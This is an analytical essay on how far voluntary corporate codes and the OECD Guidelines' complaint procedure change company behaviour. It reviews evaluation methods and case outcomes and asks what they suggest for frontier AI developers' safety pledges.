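# Do voluntary corporate codes change behaviour, and what does the record predict for frontier AI safety pledges?

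## What voluntary codes are and how their effects are measured

A voluntary code is a published set of standards that a company agrees to follow, or is asked to follow, with no legal penalty for breaking it. Codes cover pollution, factory safety, bribery and the running of nuclear plants, and since 2023 the companies that build the most capable AI systems have made similar promises about safety. Standards that governments issue or back without making them legally binding are usually called soft law. The OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises, recommendations from 52 governments on responsible business conduct, date from 1976 and are among the oldest examples still in use.

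*Setting New Global Rules* (2005) sorts codes into two groups by who writes them. Governments, international bodies, trade unions, churches and consumer groups write codes to guide or restrain companies. Companies and their trade associations write codes for themselves, and these may serve purposes other than social responsibility. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, collected 233 codes for a 1999 inventory, and most came from individual companies. Industry-wide codes are rarer. Nash, in *Industry Codes of Practice*, found that only about seven of the thousands of national trade associations in the United States had a code of environmental management.

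When governments are involved in voluntary codes, the pressure they put on companies varies. Harrison, in *Challenges in Evaluating Voluntary Environmental Programs*, distinguishes negotiated agreements, where officials strongly expect compliance and often hint that they will pass a law without it, from open challenges that any company may ignore. In the most studied challenge, the 33/50 programme, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked companies in 1991 to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33% by the end of 1992 and 50% by the end of 1995. About 13% of the firms it contacted agreed.

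### Why companies join

Harrison gives three reasons why a profit-seeking firm might do more than the law requires. It may save money, for instance by wasting less energy. It may want to please customers, investors, lenders or its own workers. Or it may hope to prevent a new law. The third reason depends on regulatory threat, the prospect that governments will legislate if voluntary action fails, and there is good evidence that companies take this threat seriously. In a European Commission survey that Harrison cites, roughly two thirds of industry respondents named the chance to avoid or postpone regulation as the most important benefit of voluntary environmental agreements.

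Firms in one industry often share a reputation. After a gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the share prices of other chemical companies fell too. Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, explains that people who cannot tell a careful chemical firm from a careless one will blame them all. A careful firm then has a reason to want its rivals to behave better, and an industry code is one way to get that. Nash adds that such codes tend to appear in industries like chemicals, oil and timber, which sell mainly to other manufacturers, so the public sees their accidents but seldom their benefits. Drug companies, which also make hazardous chemicals but whose customers feel the benefits, had no plans for a code.

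A shared reputation also lets companies free ride, benefiting from the good name a code gives the whole industry without the expense of following it. A company can do this by staying out or by joining and doing nothing. Joining may benefit it more, since members can advertise their membership. Lenox argues that joining without complying will attract the worst performers unless the code's managers check on members and expel those who fail. His research with King on Responsible Care, the US chemical industry's code, found that dirtier firms were more likely to join. Expulsion is close to the limit of what an industry can do, because competition law forbids firms to act together against a rival that refuses to sign.

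### Signing, publishing, practising, and reducing harm

A company that "follows a code" may have signed it, published a policy, changed what its staff do, or reduced the harm the code addresses. A company can do each of these without doing the next.

Signing can take very little effort. To join 33/50, a firm only had to write to the EPA promising some reduction in any of the chemicals, and it received a certificate of appreciation. Policies also differ in how specific they are. Nash compares two codes that both make companies responsible for their products after sale. The American textile code required members to describe how they had worked with suppliers and customers on environmental concerns, which a firm could do in a paragraph. The chemical distributors' code required members to stop selling to customers whose practices were inconsistent with it.

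In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, Bromley and Powell (2012) note that "decoupling" is commonly understood as adopting a policy on paper without changing practice. They draw attention to a second gap, where an organisation carries out its policy but the activity has little to do with the goal. Audits can miss both. Harrison notes that under the Canadian version of Responsible Care, independent auditors checked whether a plant had all the parts of an environmental management system in place, but not how much it polluted.

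Even when plants release less pollution, the harm it does may not fall. Between 1993 and 1998, the weight of toxic substances that Canadian plants reported releasing on site fell by 30%, but when Harrison and Antweiler weighted the same releases by toxicity, the total rose by 9%.

Evaluators often measure only the early steps because nobody has recorded the later ones. In 1997 the European Commission examined 137 voluntary agreements and found that 118 did not require firms to report monitoring results and 47 did not require any monitoring.

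### What counts as an effect

Suppose the data do exist, and that members of a code have cut their emissions. That alone proves little, since emissions may have been falling everywhere because of new technology, a recession or a law. Bennear and Coglianese (2004), in *Evaluating Environmental Policies*, define the effect of a programme as the change in outcomes that would not have occurred but for the programme. For a code, that gives a simple subtraction:

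*effect of the code = change among members − change the same members would have shown without the code*

In an invented example, the members of a code cut their emissions from 100 to 80 over five years, and their association truthfully reports a 20% improvement. Over the same period, comparable companies outside the code go from 100 to 75. If the members would have matched those companies without the code, its effect is −20 − (−25) = +5. Members emitted five units more than they would have without it, perhaps because membership relieved some of the pressure on them to cut emissions.

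Darnall and Sides of George Mason University looked at more than 30,000 firms and found that participants in voluntary environmental programmes did worse than firms that stayed out, according to EPOnline's *Study* (2008).

The subtraction is reliable only if members and non-members are comparable, but companies choose whether to join, so the two groups probably differed before the code existed. A difference that comes from who joins, rather than from the code, is called a selection effect. It will make the code look more effective than it is if the firms that sign had already planned to clean up, and may make it look less effective if dirty firms sign for cover. Harrison thinks overestimates are more common where joining brings no subsidy, because firms that have already paid for improvements have a strong reason to join and take the credit.

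Harrison's analysis of the EPA's 33/50 programme shows how much a voluntary programme's apparent effect can shrink under closer measurement. By 1995, releases of the 17 chemicals it covered had fallen 55% from their 1988 level, and the EPA and others cited the programme as a success. But the programme only began in 1991, and more than a quarter of the fall came before that. Counting from 1990, the drop was 47%, which includes cuts by companies that never joined. Participants cut their releases by 55% between 1990 and 1995, compared with 36% for non-participants. That 19-point difference amounts to 11% of all companies' 1990 releases. Harrison considers even 11% too high, because the firms under most pressure to cut were also the most likely to join, and because an international treaty was already phasing out two of the chemicals, which accounted for 27% of the reductions after 1990.

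If companies adopt a code to prevent a law, the code should be compared with that law. A code that is better than nothing can still leave the public worse off than the law would have. Hardly anyone can measure this difference, because the law was never passed, but it is the right comparison for any code that an industry offers as a substitute for legislation.

### Estimating the missing comparison

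Researchers cannot observe the same company both inside and outside a code at once, so they have to estimate what members would have done without it. There are several methods for this, and the results depend heavily on which one they use.

The most direct method is to match each member with a non-member of the same size, age and line of business, then average the differences in their outcomes. Exact matches become impossible to find when there are many characteristics, so researchers often match on each firm's estimated probability of joining instead. Regression serves the same purpose by holding those characteristics constant statistically. Both methods adjust only for differences recorded in the data. Bennear and Coglianese give the example of plant managers who care personally about the environment. Such managers are more likely both to join a voluntary programme and to pollute less without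 it, and no public database records how much they care.

Differences-in-differences, which compares how much each group changed after the code began, solves part of that problem. If members in the invented example instead went from 90 to 70, while non-members still went from 100 to 75, members would have fallen by 20 units and non-members by 25, so the estimated effect would again be +5. Comparing only the final year would favour the code because members end five units cleaner, but they also began ten units cleaner. The method removes any gap between the groups that stays constant over time, including any caused by committed managers. It fails if the groups were already on different paths, for example because companies signed just as they were about to replace old equipment. It also needs figures from before the code began.

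An instrumental variable affects whether companies join a code but has no other effect on their behaviour. Bennear and Coglianese imagine an agency that sends invitations to a random sample of plants. Suppose 40% of invited plants join, compared with 10% of the rest, and invited plants emit three tonnes less on average. The invitations raised participation by 30 percentage points, so the plants that joined because of them must have cut about ten tonnes each on average (3 ÷ 0.3). This estimate doesn't apply to plants that would have joined regardless or never. Good instruments are also hard to find. The EPA did send letters for 33/50, but it wrote first to the 600 companies with the largest releases, not to a random sample.

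Randomised trials avoid the selection problem by choosing participants at random, but they are very rare in this field. The best example is *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law* (Boudreau, 2024), a trial run with a group of American clothing retailers and 84 of their Bangladeshi supplier factories. The law already required these factories to have safety committees, but few complied. Boudreau randomly assigned 41 factories to a programme in which the retailers enforced the rule, and 43 to wait. Towards the end of the programme, 56% of the first group had carried out a risk assessment, compared with 15% of those waiting, according to *Foreign multinational enforcement of local workplace safety laws in Bangladesh*, a summary by the research centre J-PAL.

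That is strong evidence that pressure from a large customer changes practice, but weaker evidence about codes themselves, because the trial tested enforcement of an existing law and no factory in it had chosen whether to sign anything. A few months after the programme ended, committees in the waiting factories were also working about as well as the others, probably because managers there knew their turn was coming. When a code or the threat behind it changes the behaviour of outsiders too, comparing members with outsiders understates the effect. This problem can affect every design described here.

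Stock-price event studies measure what investors expect a company to gain or lose financially by joining a code. Researchers take the movement in the company's share price around the announcement and subtract the movement that the general market would predict. Fisher-Vanden and Thorburn (2011), in *Voluntary Corporate Environmental Initiatives and Shareholder Wealth*, found that shares fell by about 1% on average when companies joined Climate Leaders, an EPA programme on greenhouse gases, and by a further 1.1% when they later announced a specific target. Joining Ceres, whose environmental principles were broader and vaguer, had no significant effect. The fall suggests that investors expected the Climate Leaders pledge to cost companies money and did not see it as an empty promise. The method cannot show whether emissions then fell. Investors' reactions also vary by region. *Glass Houses?*,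 which covers 175 multinationals that joined the United Nations Global Compact, a general code of business conduct, reports negative returns for American firms and positive ones for European firms.

Studies of the same programme can reach different conclusions depending on which plants they compare. Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick*, studied 2,034 plants whose parent companies had all joined 33/50, and compared plants that made their own commitment with plants that did not. Emissions fell, but the fall was unrelated to whether a plant had made a commitment. Bi and Khanna, who also included plants belonging to companies outside the programme, had found a significant reduction. The narrower comparison removes many differences between companies, but it would miss a real effect if head offices joined and then told all their plants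 to cut emissions, including those that made no commitment. Matisoff (2015), in *Sources of specification errors in the assessment of voluntary environmental programs*, argues that the models researchers use to correct for self-selection may also remove the means by which programmes work. If a code works by making managers care more, for example, adjusting for how much managers care would hide its effect. A null result therefore doesn't always prove that a programme failed, though these objections don't make the headline figures that sponsors publish any more reliable.

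All of these methods will be harder to apply to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Several made public safety promises at the White House in 2023, and more did so around a summit in Seoul in 2024. Many have since published a safety framework, a policy stating which dangerous capabilities the company tests its models for and what it will do if it finds them. Researchers mostly can't use matching or randomisation here, because only a handful of such companies exist, most of the leading ones signed, and no public register records the harm or risk from their models in the way that American factories must report toxic releases. They can instead follow individual promises and see what a company did when keeping one became expensive. The older industries, where researchers had hundreds of firms to compare,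 are a guide to what to expect.

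## OECD complaints: the procedure and 25 years of outcomes

Governments adopt the OECD Guidelines and address them to every multinational operating in or from their territory. Companies do not sign them, so researchers cannot compare members with non-members. Anyone who believes a company has ignored the Guidelines can complain to a National Contact Point (NCP), an office that every adhering government must run. The outcomes of these complaints are the main evidence on whether the Guidelines change what companies do.

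In 1984, eight years after adopting the Guidelines, governments created the NCPs to promote them. The 2000 revision made complaints possible. In 2011 governments added a chapter on human rights, which quickly became the most cited chapter in complaints. In 2023 they asked NCPs to follow up on complaints after closing them, and made regular peer reviews of NCPs compulsory. NCPs took six years to receive their first 100 complaints. In 2025 alone they received 120, according to the OECD's annual report for that year, *National Contact Points for Responsible Business Conduct* (2026).

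### The five steps of a complaint

A complaint is officially called a "specific instance". If it concerns more than one adhering country, the NCPs involved first agree which of them will lead. In 15 of the complaints that NCPs closed in 2025, the company had its headquarters in one adhering country and the factory in dispute was in another. The headquarters NCP led in 10 of them. The OECD attributes this partly to a preference, among NCPs and the parties, for changing policy at head office over intervening at the site.

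The lead NCP then makes an initial assessment, ideally within three months, of whether the issues deserve further examination. It checks that the complaint is genuine, falls under the Guidelines and has some supporting evidence. Accepting a complaint doesn't mean the NCP thinks the company is at fault. Lack of evidence has been the most common reason for rejection. *Remedy Remains Rare* (Daniel, Wilde-Ramsing and colleagues, 2015) examined 250 complaints from communities, individuals and NGOs, and counted 43 that NCPs rejected for this reason. NCPs rejected others because a court was already hearing the same dispute, or because they thought mediation was unlikely to succeed.

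If the NCP accepts the complaint, it offers its "good offices", which usually means mediation. Both sides must agree to take part and settle terms such as confidentiality, and some complaints end at this stage. According to OECD Watch, a network of more than 100 civil society organisations that monitors the system, the Italian NCP once proposed terms barring the parties from revealing that the complaint existed, and the complainant refused them. Agreements reached through mediation are also often confidential.

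The NCP closes the complaint with a public final statement, whether or not the parties agree, and usually uses it to recommend changes for the company to make. Some NCPs also publish a determination of whether the company followed the Guidelines. All seven determinations in 2025 went against the company. The last step is follow-up, often after a year, when the NCP asks whether the company has done what it agreed to or what the NCP recommended. NCPs planned follow-up for two thirds of the complaints they concluded in 2025, but they carry out less follow-up than they plan.

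An NCP cannot make a company attend mediation, fine it, or order it to compensate anyone. *Outcomes from OECD National Contact Point cases*, which Nieuwenkamp wrote while chairing the OECD's working party on responsible business conduct, describes NCPs as "not a court nor arbitrator". They can recommend compensation or help the parties negotiate it. Otherwise the pressure on a company comes from publicity and, in a few countries, from other parts of government. About one in six NCPs reports complaints involving a company to the officials who decide on export credits and similar support.

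### Outcomes in 2025

NCPs received 120 complaints in 2025, more than double the previous record of 58, set in 2020. Individuals filed 71% of the 2025 complaints, up from 23% in 2024, while the numbers from NGOs and trade unions hardly changed. The OECD thinks publicity may explain part of the rise, and NCPs have asked for training on handling AI-generated complaints. NCPs closed 56 complaints in 2025, so the number of open complaints grew by 64.

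Of those 56, NCPs rejected 26 and accepted 30. Mediation took place in 12 of the accepted complaints (40%), and three of those 12 (25%) ended in agreement. The success rate for mediation had been 57% in 2024 and 73% in 2023. Complaints took an average of 29 months to conclude, six months less than in 2024 but about twice the 12 to 14 months that the Guidelines suggest.

Yet the OECD also counts seven agreements for 2025, and its other figures support the higher number. The seven determinations amounted to 30% of the accepted complaints that ended without agreement. That implies about 23 such complaints, which leaves seven of the 30 with an agreement. Presumably, then, four agreements were reached without formal mediation. This also happened in 2024, when four of the seven agreements followed mediation and two came from talks outside the NCP process, according to the OECD's *National Contact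 Points for Responsible Business Conduct in a changing landscape*.

The mediation rate fell by more than half in the past two years, but if we count every agreement, complainants were about as likely to get one as before.

| Complaints ending in agreement | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Of those mediated | 4 of 7 (57%) | 3 of 12 (25%) |
| Of those accepted | 7 of 30 (23%) | 7 of 30 (23%) |
| Of all those closed | 7 of 52 (13%) | 7 of 56 (13%) |

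The OECD gives some of these figures only as percentages, and the whole numbers are calculated from them. More companies came to mediation in 2025, and some of the additional ones may have been reluctant. But with seven or 12 mediations a year, one or two results can change the rate a lot. The records are also inconsistent. For 2024, the OECD put the share of complaints without agreement that led to a determination at 22% in one annual report and 12% in the next.

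At 2025 rates, roughly 40 of every 100 NGO complaints would end in an agreement or a public finding in the NGO's favour. NCPs accepted 86% of the NGO complaints they closed that year, compared with 63% of those from trade unions and 39% of those from individuals. If 40% of the 86 accepted complaints went to mediation, or 34, and a quarter of the mediations succeeded, about nine complaints would end in agreement. Including agreements reached by other routes brings the rate to seven for every 30 accepted complaints, or about 20 in total. Of the other 66 accepted complaints, about 20 would lead to a determination against the company.

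That estimate is probably too high. Only the 86% rate is specific to NGOs, and it comes from 14 complaints. The other rates cover all complainants, and Nieuwenkamp notes that trade unions have historically done better than NGOs. A union may only want the company to recognise it or resume talks, which is often simpler to arrange than a remedy for harm done by a distant supplier.

### Is remedy rare?

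Daniel and colleagues, writing for OECD Watch, reached a much bleaker figure. Of the 250 complaints they studied, which dated from 2001 to 2015, 35 (14%) had any result that might have helped to put right the harm. Twenty led to a statement by the NCP or the company that acknowledged wrongdoing, and 20 led to an improvement in company policy or in the company's procedures for checking its own risks. Three directly improved conditions for the people harmed, and none brought compensation. Some complaints had more than one of these results.

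OECD Watch has published yearly reviews since then, again covering only complaints from communities and NGOs. For 2017, it found some element of remedy in five of 18 concluded complaints. One of the five brought compensation, which the brewer Heineken paid to former employees in the Democratic Republic of Congo. For 2018, *The State of Remedy under the OECD Guidelines* (2019) lists two of 12. The next few years were worse. *The State of Remedy 2020* records one agreement among 14 concluded complaints, *State of Remedy 2021* (2022) two among 22, and *Examining outcomes of complaints concluded in 2022* one among 23, for a total of four agreements in 59 complaints.

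The reviews have become more favourable since. NCPs began to reject fewer complaints and issue more determinations in 2022, and they facilitated three agreements in 2023 (OECD Watch, *Analysing community and NGO-led complaints concluded in 2023*) and three more in 2024 (OECD Watch, *State of Remedy 2024*). In *State of Remedy 2025* (2026), OECD Watch credits many complaints with contributing to remedy and changing business practices, but it still argues that companies won't act responsibly under voluntary standards alone and that governments need to pass binding rules.

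Nieuwenkamp thought the 2015 study gave an "overly negative impression". He pointed out that 47% of the complaints NCPs accepted between 2011 and 2016 ended in some form of agreement, as did 60% of mediated complaints in 2016. He agreed that compensation was rare.

Much of the gap between 14% and 47% comes from the choice of denominator. Daniel and colleagues divided by all complaints filed, while Nieuwenkamp divided by those that NCPs had accepted. In 2018, for example, four complaints reached agreement after mediation. The OECD divided the four by the 11 complaints that NCPs had mediated and reported a rate of 36%. OECD Watch divided the same four by all 34 complaints concluded that year and reported 9%, although four out of 34 is 12%.

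Daniel and colleagues found that NCPs had rejected 52% of the complaints filed since 2012 and that 10% had led to any remedy. If NCPs also accepted about half of all complaints in Nieuwenkamp's period, his 47% of accepted complaints would be about 23% of complaints filed. On this rough estimate, the difference in denominators accounts for about two thirds of the gap between 47% and 10%.

Timing explains some of the rest. The 2015 study counted complaints that were still open, and about a third of those filed since 2012 dated from 2014 or 2015. Complaints commonly take more than two years, so many of these could not yet have had a result, and the 10% is too low as an estimate of how complaints end. Including trade unions in the OECD's figures has the opposite effect.

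The remaining difference is in what counts as success. The OECD counts agreements, whether they contain compensation or only a promise to keep talking. OECD Watch counts remedy, which may not include a promise to keep talking but does include a determination that the company broke the Guidelines, even if the parties never agreed on anything. The 14% depends heavily on these determinations, since 11 of the 20 complaints that produced a statement of wrongdoing produced nothing else.

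Nieuwenkamp objected that the study looked for remedy "on the ground" even where complainants had asked only for a change of policy. He added that a company linked to a harm only through a supplier is expected to put pressure on that supplier, but does not owe compensation itself. This is a fair criticism of the study's most quoted finding, that 1% of complaints directly improved conditions for victims. It has less force against the 14% figure, which already includes policy changes.

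He also argued that NCPs reject many complaints for good reasons, such as a lack of evidence or a court case on the same facts, and that these rejections should not count as failures. Excluding them is reasonable when judging how well NCPs mediate. But the NCPs themselves decide what to reject, so one that turned away every difficult complaint would score very well on his measure. Nieuwenkamp conceded that some had set too high a standard for accepting complaints.

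His 47% is the better guide to what happens once an NCP has accepted a complaint. For someone deciding whether to file, the success rate among all closed complaints is more useful. About 13% of those ended in an agreement in both 2024 and 2025, and the success rate is higher if the complainant would also value a determination.

Neither side's count can establish how far the Guidelines change behaviour. An agreement to adopt a human rights policy is only a promise, and the company might have written the policy anyway. But companies may also take more care because they know someone could file a complaint. A count of complaints would miss that effect, as well as people who had good grounds but could not afford to pursue a complaint.

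### Why NCPs differ

Averages across the 52 NCPs hide large differences between them. In 2021, NCPs rejected 11 of the 22 complaints that OECD Watch reviewed, and the Korean NCP made eight of those rejections. Without Korea, the rate would have been three in 14. The Guidelines call for "functional equivalence", meaning that every NCP should be equally effective, but they let each government decide how to organise its own.

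One reason for the differences is that NCPs disagree about how much evidence a complaint needs. It has to be "substantiated", but the Guidelines don't define the word. According to Nieuwenkamp, governments concluded in 2011 that reasonable plausibility was enough. A year later, landowners in Mexico complained about a mine and supplied independent tests showing that its waste water contained five times the safe level of arsenic for drinking water. Daniel and colleagues report that the Mexican NCP rejected the complaint because the facts were not "proven" and the tests were not official. A Canadian government office that handles mining disputes judged a complaint about the same project substantiated.

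Staffing varies just as much. In 2025 the average NCP had the equivalent of 1.79 full-time staff, but staffing ranged from 0.1 to seven, and a quarter of all staff were new to the job. Small offices struggle to handle complaints promptly. In 2024 New Zealand's NCP formally closed eight complaints it had received in 2015, and Argentina's spent more than 12 years on one about an oil refinery. Each had less than one full-time post in 2025.

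Money also affects who can take part, because many NCPs expect complainants to pay for translation and travel. When factory unions from Thailand and the Philippines complained about a Swiss clothing company, the Swiss NCP refused to fund their travel or hold a meeting in Asia. In a different dispute, the Dutch NCP offered to mediate in Manila.

More staff would help, but Korea's experience suggests that staff alone aren't enough. Its NCP was among the better staffed in 2025, with more than three full-time posts. Governments have also been slow to add staff. Eight NCPs reported in 2025 on their progress in following their peer reviewers' advice. They had fully carried out 53% of it, and some of the advice they found hardest to follow concerned resources and structure.

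NCPs also differ in how close they are to the government of the day. Twenty consist of officials from a single ministry or agency, fourteen combine officials with representatives of business, unions or civil society, and four consist of experts from outside government. A ministry that promotes trade or investment may not want to embarrass a large company, and companies can try to use political contacts.

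The clearest example comes from Canada, where an NGO accused a property company, Sakto, of failing to disclose where its money came from. The Canadian NCP drafted an acceptance of the complaint in October 2016 and a rejection five months later. The NCP said in its public statement that Sakto had involved a member of parliament and that the company's lawyers had written to a deputy minister. In 2018 it replaced that statement with a one-page version that left out both details. The NCP blamed the NGO for breaching confidentiality, but OECD Watch says the NGO only went public after the NCP had changed its mind. The record doesn't prove that pressure caused the reversal, but a more independent office would have been more credible.

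The most important difference between NCPs for a complainant may be whether they will issue determinations. Only seven NCPs did so in complaints closed over the three years to 2025. More than half of all NCPs received two complaints or fewer in that time, so some may not have had the occasion. Others refuse on principle. New Zealand's NCP, for instance, has said its role is not to judge whether a company breached the Guidelines. A mediator who may later rule against one side could find it harder to win that side's trust.

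OECD Watch argues that mediation under the Guidelines differs from mediation of an ordinary private dispute, because governments have already set the standard and the parties shouldn't be able to bargain it away. In practice, a company also has little to lose by refusing to mediate if the NCP will simply close the file.

The OECD's figures don't show whether determinations discourage companies from negotiating or encourage them to. Company refusals accounted for 64% of failures to agree in 2023 and 39% in 2025, while the share of complaints ending without agreement that led to a determination fell much less, from 36% to 30%. Complainants have limited say over which kind of NCP handles their complaint, since that often depends on where the company has its headquarters.

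## What companies did after an OECD complaint

A complaint can end in an agreement or an adverse finding without the company changing anything it does. To find out what companies promised to change, Alison Holm and Jasper Hotho of Copenhagen Business School reviewed all 425 complaints filed between 2000 and 2018. *Understanding the effectiveness of OECD National Contact Points* (Holm 2022) reports that 34 of them concerned human rights, passed the National Contact Point's initial assessment and led the company to make some commitment. NGOs filed 27 of the 34, and trade unions filed five.

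Those 34 are 8% of the 425 complaints, but that is not a success rate, because many of the complaints did not concern human rights and NCPs had rejected others. The study is more useful for what the commitments contained. On average, companies made between two and three kinds of commitment per complaint.

| What the company did or promised | Complaints | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Talk further with the people affected or other parties | 21 | Cermaq, a Norwegian fish farmer, would seek agreements with indigenous people |
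| Adopt new policies or practices | 20 | Andritz, an Austrian engineering company, would write procedures on human rights and the environment |
| Raise the issue with governments or business partners | 15 | Louis Dreyfus, a commodity trader, would keep pressing the Uzbek authorities about child labour |
| Acknowledge responsibility | 14 | FIFA accepted a responsibility to reduce risks after a complaint about Qatar |
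| Assess its own impact | 11 | Arla, a Danish dairy company, would carry out human rights assessments after a complaint about milk powder sales in Côte d'Ivoire |
| Repair the harm | 5 | Kinross, a Canadian mining company, would repair homes in Brazil |
| Stop the activity | 4 | SOCO International, an oil company |
| Learn more about the issue | 2 | GSL, which ran immigration detention in Australia, would consult experts on staff training |

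A company can keep many of these promises by holding a meeting or publishing a document. Only five of the 34 complaints led to a promise to repair the harm. Holm regards a commitment as a necessary first step and notes that others can hold a company to a public one. But he warns that a commitment does not guarantee action.

NCPs seldom ask companies to repair damage either. Outcomes are available for 81 environmental complaints that NCPs concluded between 2000 and April 2025. Twenty ended in an agreement reached through the NCP, though six of those agreements covered only part of the dispute. The parties settled privately in eight more. Companies refused to take part in 22 cases, and complainants refused in six. NCPs made recommendations in 53 of the 81 cases, with 244 separate requests in total. In five of these requests, they asked a company to deal with damage it had already done, for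 instance by cleaning up pollution or paying compensation. In the others, they mostly asked for things like consulting local communities and giving them more information.

Many NCPs believe they should address only a company's future conduct. The Finnish NCP, in a complaint about the engineering firm Pöyry, held that it had no authority to recommend compensation or repairs. The Guidelines don't impose that limit, and since 2011 they have included a recommendation that companies remedy harm they cause. An NCP may find it easier to persuade a reluctant company to join talks if the talks exclude past harm, but complainants whose land is already polluted then have little to gain.

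### How often companies did what NCPs asked

NCPs followed up on their recommendations in 31 of the environmental complaints, but reports are available for only 15. Companies had fully complied in three, partly complied in eight and done nothing in three. In the remaining case, the NCP didn't examine whether the company had complied.

NCPs assessed compliance in 14 of the 53 complaints that led to recommendations, and only three of those 14 companies had done everything asked of them. The public cannot tell what happened in the other 39. The rate of full compliance across all 53 could be anywhere from 6%, if none of those 39 companies fully complied, to 79%, if all of them did. Judging by the 14 assessed companies, it is probably much closer to 6%. Many companies also did little or nothing about the recommendations that the Dutch NCP issued between 2011 and 2021.

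More recent follow-up is just as limited. Of the complaints that NCPs concluded in 2024, 16 had plans for follow-up, yet the OECD counted only six follow-ups on recommendations in 2025. Two companies had carried out all the recommendations and two had carried out none. For the other two, the NCP reported what each side said and drew no conclusion. If these six don't overlap with the environmental complaints, the two groups include 18 assessed cases, in which five companies complied fully, eight partly and five not at all.

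These cases may not be typical. A company with progress to report has more reason to answer an NCP's letter, which would make compliance look more common than it is. On the other hand, NCPs might try harder to follow up the disputes that worry them most. Even when a company complied fully, the complaint may not have caused the change.

### Five companies

The best evidence that a complaint changed a company's conduct comes from Heineken. Its Congolese subsidiary, Bralima, dismissed 168 workers between 1999 and 2003, when the country was at war. As Holm recounts in *Corrective Corporate Responses to Accusations of Misconduct on Societal Issues* (2022), the workers alleged that Heineken had deprived them of social benefits by seeking permission for the mass dismissals from armed rebels rather than the central government. They complained to the Dutch NCP in December 2015. Heineken agreed to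 mediation, hired an NCP-approved expert in Congolese labour law, and met the former workers twice.

In August 2017 the two sides reached an agreement and kept its terms confidential. According to OECD Watch, the Dutch newspaper NRC reported the same day that Heineken had paid €1.1 million (about US$1.3 million at the time). OECD Watch's *Six secrets to success* puts the total at about US$2 million, with up to US$45,000 for some workers and widows. The average for each of the 168 workers was between about US$8,000 and US$12,000, depending on which total is right.

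Heineken probably would not have paid this money without the complaint. The workers filed it more than 12 years after the dismissals, and Holm notes that they had little leverage over the company. Voluntary standards can therefore lead to compensation, even for people in a weak position.

The evidence that Heineken later changed its conduct is less clear. The company also promised a policy on operating in volatile and conflict-affected countries, and the Dutch NCP later concluded that the parties had fully carried out their agreement, according to the OECD's *Former employees of Bralima & Heineken and Bralima*. In 2019 four other former Bralima employees complained that the company had dismissed them unlawfully and miscalculated or withheld their compensation. The NCP rejected their complaint because it regarded individual labour disputes as outside the Guidelines, according to the OECD.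 Heineken sold its brewery in the Congolese city of Bukavu for one euro in November 2025. The following April, 22 former workers filed a new complaint alleging illegal dismissals, human rights violations and corruption, many of them connected to the current armed conflict, OECD Watch reports. These are only allegations, but they concern the kind of situation that the promised policy should cover.

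Bonsucro, an organisation that certifies sugar as sustainable, took much longer to reach an agreement. In March 2019 three NGOs complained to the UK NCP about alleged human rights violations in Cambodia by Mitr Phol, a Thai sugar company and Bonsucro member. Mediation failed. In January 2022 the NCP found that Bonsucro had readmitted Mitr Phol without properly examining its human rights record or using its influence over the company. The NCP rejected the allegation that Bonsucro lacked an effective grievance procedure.

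The NCP contacted the parties again in September 2024 as part of its follow-up. According to the OECD, they resumed talks outside the NCP process in January 2025 and later told the NCP they had reached an agreement on the underlying issues. The order of events suggests that follow-up can matter even after mediation has failed. The adverse finding alone had not produced an agreement in more than two and a half years, though it may have strengthened the NGOs' position once talks resumed. The OECD does not describe the agreement's terms, so it is hard to say how much anyone in Cambodia gained.

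The case of Telenor, a Norwegian telecommunications company, shows how an early agreement can fail. In July 2021 SOMO, a Dutch research organisation, complained on behalf of 474 civil society groups in Myanmar about Telenor's decision to sell its business there to M1 Group, a Lebanese investment company. The groups argued that Telenor had not properly examined the risks of the sale. After mediation the parties signed a memorandum of understanding that provided for an independent study of Myanmar's communications sector. They also agreed to explore a relief scheme for people whose digital records put them at risk.

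The parties then disagreed about the relief scheme, and a further mediation session on the study never took place. In December 2025 the Norwegian NCP found that Telenor's human rights checks had been insufficient and that the company should take an active role in remedying the harm. It recommended that Telenor keep working towards a relief scheme, including financial support, and planned to check on progress a year later. More than four years after the complaint, people in Myanmar were still waiting for the scheme, even though the case could have been counted as a success much earlier on the basis of signed agreements.

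An international alliance of app-based drivers filed a complaint against Uber in April 2021. The two sides never entered mediation because they couldn't agree on its terms, and the Dutch NCP published its findings in May 2025. It found a significant risk that drivers earned less than a living wage, and criticised Uber for not adequately involving them in decisions about their work. It also found that Uber's practice of deactivating drivers' accounts fell short on transparency, non-discrimination and the means to appeal, especially given the risks of letting algorithms make such decisions. The OECD records the NCP's recommendations, including one on achieving a living wage, but no change by Uber in response. The NCP planned to follow up in May 2026.

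Shein, the fast-fashion retailer, took part in mediation after two French members of parliament complained in June 2023, but the talks failed. In September 2025 the French NCP found that Shein had breached several parts of the Guidelines. Shein disputed the analysis. The NCP acknowledged that the company had made efforts to formalise a sustainability policy since the complaint began. The complaint may have prompted this, but a large retailer facing public criticism has other reasons to write such a policy. The NCP also recommended that Shein revise its business model and disclose financial information, and planned to check within a year whether it had done so.

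How much the complainants wanted probably explains some of these differences. Heineken could settle with 168 people for a sum that was tiny by its standards, without committing to pay anyone else. Paying every Uber driver a living wage would be a large and permanent cost, and Shein's profits depend on its business model. Five cases can't establish a rule, and complainants with modest demands may have other advantages. But a procedure without penalties plausibly works best where companies can comply cheaply.

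### Where the pressure comes from

Since NCPs can't penalise anyone, companies that respond must have some other reason. Holm, Hotho and their colleague Larissa Rabbiosi compared complaints to find out which combinations of circumstances brought companies into dialogue. Holm describes three. In the first, the complainants had standing and expertise, and the issue had received little public attention. In the second, the complainants were powerful, even though the issue was neither prominent nor especially severe. In the third, the issue was both severe and publicly visible, which could bring a company to talks even if the matter was not urgent and had little connection to the company's stated values.

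#### Share prices

If complaints damage a company's reputation, its share price might fall when one becomes public. Mueller and Roviello (2021), in *Measuring the Impact of the OECD Guidelines for Multinational Companies*, tested this with an event study. They needed an estimate of how the shares would have moved without the complaint, and tried three:

- the return that the movement of the whole market would predict
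- the returns of similar companies that had not faced a complaint
- the same company's returns on other dates, when nobody had filed a complaint against it

All three comparisons showed a loss on average. The effect was strongest in the United States and Canada, and in sectors such as energy and basic materials, but share prices rose in the financial sector. Mueller and Roviello suggest that shareholders may have taken a complaint as a sign of higher future profits. If so, a complaint against a bank could reward the behaviour it was meant to discourage.

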